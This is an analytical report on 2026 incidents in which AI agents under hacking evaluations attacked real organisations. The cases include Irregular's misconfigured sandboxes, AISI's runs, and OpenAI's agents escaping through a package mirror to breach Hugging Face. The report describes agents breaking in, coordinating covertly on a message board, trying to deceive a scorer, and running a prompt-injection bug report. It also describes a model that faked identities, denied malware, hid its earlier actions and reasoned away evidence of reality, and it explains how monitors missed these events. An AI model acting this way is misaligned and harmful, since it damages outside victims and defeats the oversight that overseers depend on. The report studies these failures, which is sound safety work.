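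Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized this explanation in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He argued that Irregular had offered three different causes: a failure of its process, a limit that no check could have overcome, and an accident of timing. Only one could be the real cause, he argued, and Irregular hadn't identified it. He added that rechecking names before each run, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would directly address only the accident of timing. That seems slightly too strict, since a second check can also find something the first one missed, provided it is a better check.

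Irregular also said that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, and that the companies' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". That fairly describes the cases in which several customers' models attacked the same website, but it doesn't fit the rest of Anthropic's account. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July each involved a different fictional scenario, and the fourth, disclosed after Irregular's post, involved another. All four shared the open connection but had different victims. Woodward told The Record that incidents with the same root cause are not necessarily the same incident.

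Neither company has explained which of them was supposed to close the open internet connection, or what each thought the other was doing. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that Irregular had also given few details of how it fixed the problem.

The misunderstanding may have arisen because Irregular meant some exercises to be online, for realism, and others to be offline. The correct setting would then have varied between exercises, and a customer could easily have assumed the wrong one. Irregular's plan to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions is consistent with this explanation, but neither company has confirmed it.

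### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic found the break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed its own on 21 July. The known dates are as follows:

- **January 2026:** The early Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system.
- **April:** The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic would disclose in July takes place.
- **23 July:** Anthropic begins reviewing its test transcripts, finds signs of internet access and stops all its hacking tests the same day.
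- **24 July:** Anthropic identifies three incidents.
- **27 July:** Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations affected. It reaches two of them.
- **30 July:** Anthropic discloses the three incidents publicly while still trying to reach the third organisation.
- **August:** Anthropic finds the January incident.
- **9 September:** Anthropic discloses the January incident and says it has notified all affected parties.

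The July incidents had therefore gone unnoticed for up to three months, and the January one for about seven. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion. PyPI's security systems caught the malicious package and it was removed, but nobody traced it to Anthropic's test.

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account of its monitoring partly supports this criticism. The company had monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The biggest gap in monitoring was in tests run by outside partners.

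Reviewing a sample is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose reviewers had checked a random 5% of runs and recognised every break-in they saw. Their chance of seeing at least one of the seven runs would have been 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

Irregular gave a different reason. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks because the agent's task is to attack, so a monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour will flag almost everything. The break-ins were also rare and tended to come hundreds of turns into a run. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that a testing company should have solved this problem before offering its services.

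Irregular's argument is stronger for the agent's actions than for its network traffic. It is hard to tell from a list of commands whether an attack is aimed at a fictional company or a real one. But if an exercise is supposed to have no internet access, any traffic with outside websites is a warning sign, whatever the agent is doing, unless that traffic is needed to run the model. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for checking, but wrote that Anthropic's reply of 24 August had not addressed the question.

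Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. There were too many for people to read quickly, so Anthropic used AI agents to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online, including the record of the January break-in. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate the incidents independently.

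Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other evaluations and training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a useful but small check on the method, and the search covered only Anthropic's own records.

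## How widespread are such incidents, and how likely is one in a single test run?

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also attacked real organisations during Irregular's exercises, so one contractor's open connection affected four of the largest AI developers. AISI had another case in July, through a connection that its staff had opened on purpose. These cases show that models other than Claude also behave this way, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. The published figures imply rates from about 4 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 5.

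### Three more companies, one open connection

Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic reported its own findings to Irregular. The circumstances closely matched those of the Claude Opus 4.7 case. The prompt said there was no internet access, and the fictional target had the same name as a real website. One model, which OpenAI did not name, exploited a basic vulnerability in the real site, then found credentials and used them to operate it. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular was still investigating but had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

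In Meta's case, The Information reported that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 breached a company and made changes to its internal systems. Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a vulnerability in another company.

Google's case happened in May but was the last to become public. A Gemini model broke into three websites it mistook for part of Irregular's exercise. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), the model guessed passwords until one worked on the first site, and used credentials it had found in a public repository on the other two. Irregular said the cause was the same issue that had affected the other developers. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model stopped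 each time it realised it had reached a real company. That is better than what Opus 4.7 did, although Gemini had already broken in each time before it stopped.

Adding up these disclosures would not give the number of victims, because models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the same website. OpenAI's victim may well be the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. There may also be cases that nobody has disclosed. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, and in August it said it had timed its account to follow public comments from all the relevant customers. But Google's case emerged five weeks later. The Record pointed out that Irregular's account did not include the total number of incidents.

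Because all four developers used the same contractor, their cases are not independent evidence that test environments are badly set up, but they are better evidence about the models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Irregular thinks the name-clash case reveals little about any particular model, because most frontier models could easily exploit the poorly protected website. The weak protection explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why the models attacked a site outside the exercise.

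### What happened at AISI

From 25 to 28 July, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines separated from AISI's other systems but had open access to the internet. In 10 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to AISI's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Mythos 5 searched the internet for words connected with the exercise, found an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and wrongly decided that the project was connected to its task. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it before it becomes part of the software. Mythos 5 proposed a change that contained malicious code, then spent much of the run trying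 to get it approved.

The agent created fake identities, one of which posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed the change. It emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. It also posted a false bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, a technique called prompt injection. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, and one of its fake identities backed up the denial. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

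AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases had come close to failure, and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view to investigate whether a machine in the range was checking GitHub for updates. In the same run, it registered accounts with outside providers and put a server on the public internet holding attack code meant for software in the range. The set-up failed, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. AISI still counted these actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and the task did not require them.

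On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

### Why AISI's error was different

Irregular's open connection was a misconfiguration, but AISI intended its connection to be open. Checking whether AISI's sandbox could reach an outside website would therefore have confirmed that the environment was set up correctly.

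AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The prompt did not explain the use of the internet, and it did not tell the agents to avoid manipulating real people. AISI said that such instructions had not previously seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to teach them to behave as people intend.

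AISI had a misconfiguration too, but it was in the prompts. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable without going outside the scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with complete instructions, so correct prompts would not have prevented every case.

Outside experts disagreed about how bad AISI's decision to run the agents without any network restrictions was. Willison was surprised by the decision and thought the attacks were an unsurprising result. Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the experiment was reasonable practice, but that AISI should have had monitoring designed for it from the start. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

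Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected that people were lumping together accidental connections, deliberate ones and OpenAI's escape from a closed environment. He thought the common failure was a lack of monitoring. The dates give this view some support, since AISI's general monitoring ended its incident within about three days, whereas Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for up to seven months.

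### The rates

Anthropic's first review and AISI's report both give the number of runs they covered, so each allows a simple calculation.

| Runs counted | Total | Affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude runs in Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | about 4 in 100,000 |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models at AISI | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The AISI samples are small. Even if every run had been independent, 9 incidents in 43 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 35%. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. A result of zero is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb, if *n* independent runs produce no incident, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. That limit is about 7% for the 44 runs of the other five models combined.

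The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, though. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for two other models.

Mythos 5's rate at AISI is almost 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review, but the two organisations counted different things. Anthropic counted six runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. AISI's total might fall to one under Anthropic's standard, leaving only the run in which Mythos 5 briefly had access to a suspicious user's isolated environment. Anthropic's total would presumably rise if, like AISI, it included runs in which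 Claude tried and failed to break into an outside system.

The totals differ even more. All 122 of AISI's runs had a working internet connection. Anthropic described its 141,006 runs as ones "where Claude could have obtained internet access", so its total is a pool of runs worth searching rather than a count of open connections. SecurityWeek made a stronger claim about the same transcripts, describing them as "believed to involve internet access".

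AISI was also testing agents on two difficult ranges, and some prompts made the task look impossible. The 122 runs come from a single evaluation, which AISI reported because something had gone wrong in it. An average over all of AISI's tests could be much lower. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of how likely Mythos 5 is to attack a stranger's system in an ordinary hacking test.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its "advanced simulations". Anthropic's rate, which works out at about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with this. But Irregular did not publish the number of incidents or simulations, or explain which simulations count as advanced.

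### The chance when a connection is open

A tester deciding how carefully to check an environment needs to know how likely a break-in is if the connection turns out to be open. Anthropic's figure can't answer this question, because it combines two unknown quantities:

chance of a break-in per run = share of runs with an open connection × chance of a break-in when the connection is open

Agents attacked outsiders in six of the 141,006 runs, but the rate among runs with an open connection depends on how many runs had one. If all of them did, the rate would be about 0.004%. If only 1,000 did, it would be 0.6%, and if only 60 did, it would be 10%. The low overall rate may therefore mean that agents seldom attack outsiders when they can, or that they seldom had the chance.

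Even a count of open connections would mix exercises with very different risks. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs of the exercise with the name clash. The attack rate would be half if Anthropic ran that exercise 8 times, but 1 in 1,000 if it ran it 4,000 times. Irregular described the attacks as "a handful of cases", which makes a rate as high as half unlikely, but it published no count.

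The chance of an incident probably also depends on whether the agent gets stuck. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent was stuck before it looked outside the exercise. An agent that finds the flag in its first hour has no reason to do that. An easy exercise with an open connection could therefore run thousands of times without incident, while a broken one could lead to several attacks in a few dozen runs.

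### How a rare event becomes likely

A rate of 4 in 100,000 sounds low enough to ignore, and for a single run it nearly is. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If each run has the same small chance *p* of a break-in, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 6/141,006, the results are:

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one break-in |
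|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 19% |
| 16,300 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 88% |

Ten releases with 5,000 runs each would total 50,000 runs, enough to reach the last row of the table. At the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5, the chance of at least one incident passes 50% after three runs.

These figures assume that runs are independent, which probably makes them somewhat too high. In four of Anthropic's six runs with incidents, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Clustering like this makes a batch of runs more likely to contain no incidents, and more likely to contain several if it contains any. If those four runs count as one incident, there are three incidents in 141,006 runs, and the chance of at least one in 50,000 runs falls from 88% to about 65%.

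A small trial is therefore unlikely to reveal this problem. At Anthropic's rate, 96% of 1,000-run trials would finish without a break-in. From such a trial, the tester could use the rule of three to conclude only that the rate was probably below 3 in 1,000, a limit about 70 times Anthropic's rate. Checking the network connection directly is much quicker than waiting for an agent to find the fault.

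### What a search of 481 million transcripts can miss

Anthropic's second search covered far more than hacking tests, so dividing the seven known runs by its 481 million transcripts would give a meaningless rate of about 1 in 69 million. Most of the added transcripts probably came from settings where an attack on an outside company was unlikely. The seventh run also can't simply be added to the earlier calculation, because it came from a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

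The search was still useful for checking whether Anthropic had overlooked another serious case. But Claude reviewed only the 2% of transcripts where the first stage had found signs of internet access, so the search would have missed any incident whose transcript lacked those signs. That could happen, for example, if an agent reached an outside machine through a gateway and the transcript recorded only the gateway's internal address.

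The second stage depended on a model's judgement, which another model's writing can mislead. Anthropic found evidence of this when it tested one of its monitoring systems on the record of Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. The monitor, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's chain of thought led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the prompts, actions and results.

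Removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggested that the harm may be hard to detect from the actions and results alone. It would be harder to catch a model that broke into a stranger's machine without realising it.

The wide search did better than the monitor, since it found all four known incidents again. But a search with a 70% chance of catching each incident would find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, and undiscovered incidents may look different.

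Anthropic ruled out only further cases "of similar or worse severity", so it is also unclear how many milder ones there were, such as runs in which Claude probed an outside system and gave up. A developer that searches only its own records can miss what its models do in other organizations' tests. The attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, happened in a test run by AISI, whose own staff discovered it.

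AISI said in August that it was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 31 August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Outsiders would need to know how many of METR's runs had internet access, and how many of those gave the agent a reason to use it, to judge how reassuring the initial result is.

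## What happened when the internet connection was blocked?

The agents in Irregular's and AISI's tests found an internet connection already open, but OpenAI had blocked direct internet access in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents could still reach a shared package service that was connected to the internet. In July 2026, they used previously unknown vulnerabilities in that service to reach the internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

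### The test and the package service

The agents were working on the hacking tasks in ExploitGym. Each task gives the agent an input that triggers a known software flaw, and the agent has to turn that input into a working attack that retrieves a flag (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Under the published rules, a second AI agent reads the record of the run to check that the first used the intended flaw. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, with two hours per task.

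OpenAI's July tests were much bigger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

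OpenAI intended to isolate these agents from one another and from the internet. It explained in July that they could access the network only through its package mirror, Artifactory. The block therefore worked only as long as Artifactory did nothing for the agents except fetch packages.

### Two months of warnings

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, at first during training. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

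- **8 May:** An agent gets a spreadsheet task that depends on online files it cannot reach. It tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails, but saves a file there in the process.
- **12 May:** Another agent, whose task also depends on a missing file, leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it.
- **13 May:** Other agents find notes like this one and add their own, which turns Artifactory into a message board.
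- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet by making Artifactory send requests for them. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym test exploit a flaw in the way Artifactory renews credentials, and become administrators of the service.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detects a scan of the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find that agents are using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop.
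- **4 July:** The agents' heavy use of Artifactory makes it unavailable.
- **5–6 July:** OpenAI discovers that someone has gained administrator access. It takes the service offline, blocks the flaw, stops giving new workloads the shared credential and builds a fresh copy.
- **7 July:** The hacking tests resume.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again and create a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed these warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the responders had come across it again on 27 June.

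The July repairs fixed the known flaw, but the agents still shared one copy of Artifactory, which still had internet access. The earliest run in METR's data began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's log shows a successful outside connection at 00:06.

Rebuilding Artifactory also erased the old messages, but the research model kept what it had learned in training, which was under way while agents were using the first message board. OpenAI found that training had in rare cases rewarded the use of improvised channels, which probably made it easier for the model to come up with the idea again.

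### From a request for help to an attack

Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that it could not solve its task in the intended way, because the program never used the data that the flaw let the agent control. It asked for help by creating a folder in Artifactory with a message in the folder's name. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting their own messages. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

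They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the second check would reject a flag obtained this way. Much of their joint work therefore went into trying to deceive the automated scorer about how they had got their answers.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. OpenAI first said in July that the agents were trying to get solutions to the test. But when METR later used AI to classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals, it found that about 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer. About 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or records of other agents' runs. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two goals often overlapped.

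The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents reached Hugging Face partly because of other people's mistakes. On 9 July they took over a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in. The agents used this environment as a base for later attacks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

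On 11 July, agents uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. The datasets exploited unknown flaws in how its servers processed them, which let the agents first read credentials stored on the servers and then run commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

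The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for its internal systems and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face said in its first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

### How the attack ended

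Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a system in which language models sort through security alerts. It then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but they blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days.

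The attack had already slowed before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time. The 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the runs ended them, but could not find out what. The damage might have been worse if the agents had continued.

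OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's network set off an alert. The agents had used a publicly known Linux vulnerability to take control of a machine, and they went on to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

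The investigation that followed uncovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already done so. According to OpenAI's technical report, two credentials had already been replaced. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation.

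### Vulnerabilities and design choices

The main weaknesses in OpenAI's environment were software flaws and arrangements that OpenAI had chosen, whereas Irregular's open connection was a misconfiguration.

| Weakness | Kind | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory | Vulnerability | Internet access and, at times, control of the service |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's processing of datasets | Vulnerability | Credentials and the ability to run commands |
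| One credential shared by many workloads | Design choice | A way to post messages in May, and a starting point for gaining administrator access in June |
| One package service shared by all the agents | Design choice | A view of other agents' activity and a place to communicate |
| Tasks with no valid solution | Fault in the test | A reason to look for another way to succeed |
| Credentials left in public, and a test environment with no login | Mistakes by outsiders | Access to accounts and a base for the attack |

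The agents did not need a vulnerability to create the first message board. OpenAI had given them a credential to install packages, and the same credential let them save files where other agents could read them. In June, the shared credential made a vulnerability easier to exploit, because the flaw turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's and every agent in the test already had an ordinary one.

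Removing that credential did not solve the problem. The agents built the July message board with only the permissions needed to install packages. The mistake was relying on Artifactory, a shared service, to keep the agents apart. METR understands that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to hide one user's activity from another, so it was not malfunctioning when agents noticed one another through it.

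This kind of weakness is hard to find by comparing an environment's settings with its design, because the settings may be what the designers wanted. A reviewer would have to ask what else an agent could do with each service it can reach. For Artifactory, the reviewer would ask whether an agent can leave something there for another agent to find, and whether it can make the service contact an address the agent chooses.

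The agents still needed the vulnerabilities to get past the block on internet access. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. With that many still to be found, blocking the one OpenAI knew about in early July was unlikely to contain the agents for long.

### Impossible tasks

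No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Relative to the size of each group, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This is much stronger evidence than the handful of stuck agents in Anthropic's incidents, because it covers hundreds of agents in the same environment and the difference between the groups is very large. It also fits what the agents wrote. The agent that started the main board did so because it had concluded that its task was impossible.

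Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. The difference may arise because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by finding the flag another way.

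The designers did not intend these tasks to be impossible. A flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker control the program, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether it will. Any large set of tasks built from real flaws will therefore probably include some impossible ones, unless someone has already written a working attack for each flaw.

### Longer runs

OpenAI also varied how much reasoning each agent could use, in some cases allowing far more than its public products do. The more reasoning an agent could use, the more likely it was to take part in the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and over time they often turned to methods outside the rules.

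An agent might break more rules in a longer run because it has more time to come across an opportunity, even if it becomes no more willing to break them. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of finding the message board in each hour of work. It would have about a 2% chance of finding the board in two hours, the limit that Wang and colleagues used, and about a 38% chance in 48 hours (1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38).

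Both effects may have been at work. An agent may finish early if its task is solvable, but it can keep searching until its budget runs out if the task is impossible. OpenAI's tests therefore had a particularly risky combination of long budgets and impossible tasks.

An agent's chance of joining the attack on Hugging Face depended heavily on whether it had found the other agents on the message board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only about 6% of them used the board and 3.5% joined the attack, and these shares would be lower if it launched more. But among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that more than 90% quickly took part.

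### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to search the records.

By their second visit, the investigators had roughly 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all of the others to a particular agent. METR estimates that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90%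 of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable. Judgements about the agents' goals are less reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made mistakes, and once overlooked a large amount of data, which nobody noticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

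METR could not run new experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says none of the removed information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The investigation did not cover the events of May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publication. OpenAI's own account is the only public source on the early warnings and the decisions to let the tests continue.

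### One barrier and many agents

On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the controls allowed. Testing only the direct connection would have suggested that the sandbox was closed, even though an indirect route was open.

The number of agents made this weakness much more serious. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier and a company runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets through is about 86%, by the same calculation as for repeated test runs.

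If there is a second, equally hard barrier and the agents cannot communicate, one agent has to get past both by itself. The chance that any of the 20,000 does so is about 0.02%. If the agents can share discoveries, then once one gets past the first barrier, all the others can start on the second. The chance of a breach is then about 0.86 × 0.86, or roughly 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second barrier may add little protection when agents can share what they find.

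Agents can build on each other's work without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory readable by anyone on the network. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

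## Why did the models carry on when the systems looked real?

In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company withdrew this explanation in September. Some of the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic now thought it had been wrong to treat this as proof of what they believed. After a longer investigation, it identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in the way that favours continuing the task. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

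Researchers can test which of the two faults is responsible by making the evidence that a system is real clearer and seeing whether the model stops. A model that misreads evidence should stop once the evidence is too plain to misread, but a model that doesn't care about harm should carry on.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults before. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it was doing. In AISI's separate July test, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

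### How researchers study a model's reasons

The simplest way to investigate why a model carried on is to read its chain of thought alongside the actions that followed. But the model may have considered harm without writing it down.

Researchers can also question the model by cutting off the recorded run at a chosen point, adding a message from a human and collecting the reply. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer from a direct question about whether the model was connected to the real internet.

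Resampling means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with the text edited, to see what changes its behaviour. If researchers add a sign that the target is real and the model attacks just as often, the sign probably had little influence. The method doesn't rely on the model's own explanation of its behaviour. However, the edits may look unnatural, and another model usually has to make up the results of later tool calls. The model also still sees the earlier part of the run, so it may behave badly partly because it is continuing what it has already done.

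Anthropic used two interpretability tools to study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of plain English, but the paragraph can include invented details. The template lens gives only a score, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word, such as "probably".

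Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Resampling arguably deserves more weight here, since the main doubt is whether the model's own account is reliable. Other models graded most of the outputs, and people could not check all of the grades. A grader that is too strict will probably be too strict in every version of an experiment, so differences between versions are more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

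### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Anthropic showed each tool output from the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, without any context, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question of whether the system was real.

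At action 81, for example, the model noted that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups was typical of the real internet. At the next action, it noted that publishing a malicious package on the real PyPI would be wrong, but then concluded with fair confidence that the internet it was using was simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

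The gap between 79% and 1% doesn't prove bias by itself. The separate instances answered a direct question and hadn't read a prompt describing the exercise as an offline simulation. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to change their mind.

But Mythos 5 had a lot of evidence that the systems were real. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue it finds is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the clues are independent, ten of them change the odds of the internet being real from 1:99 to 1,024:99, which is a probability of about 91%. The calculation doesn't work if the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet, because a perfect copy would produce the same clues. The probability would then depend on how likely it was that somebody had built such a copy for a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 never systematically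 tested whether it was in a simulation.

For much of the run, the model's answers to follow-up questions also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as the evidence for this grew. When Anthropic paused the run shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged the possibility. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero after the first context compaction, around action 870. It stayed there while the model published the package, then rose to about 40% after the second compaction. The changes after each compaction suggest that what the summaries kept or left out affected the model's view of its situation.

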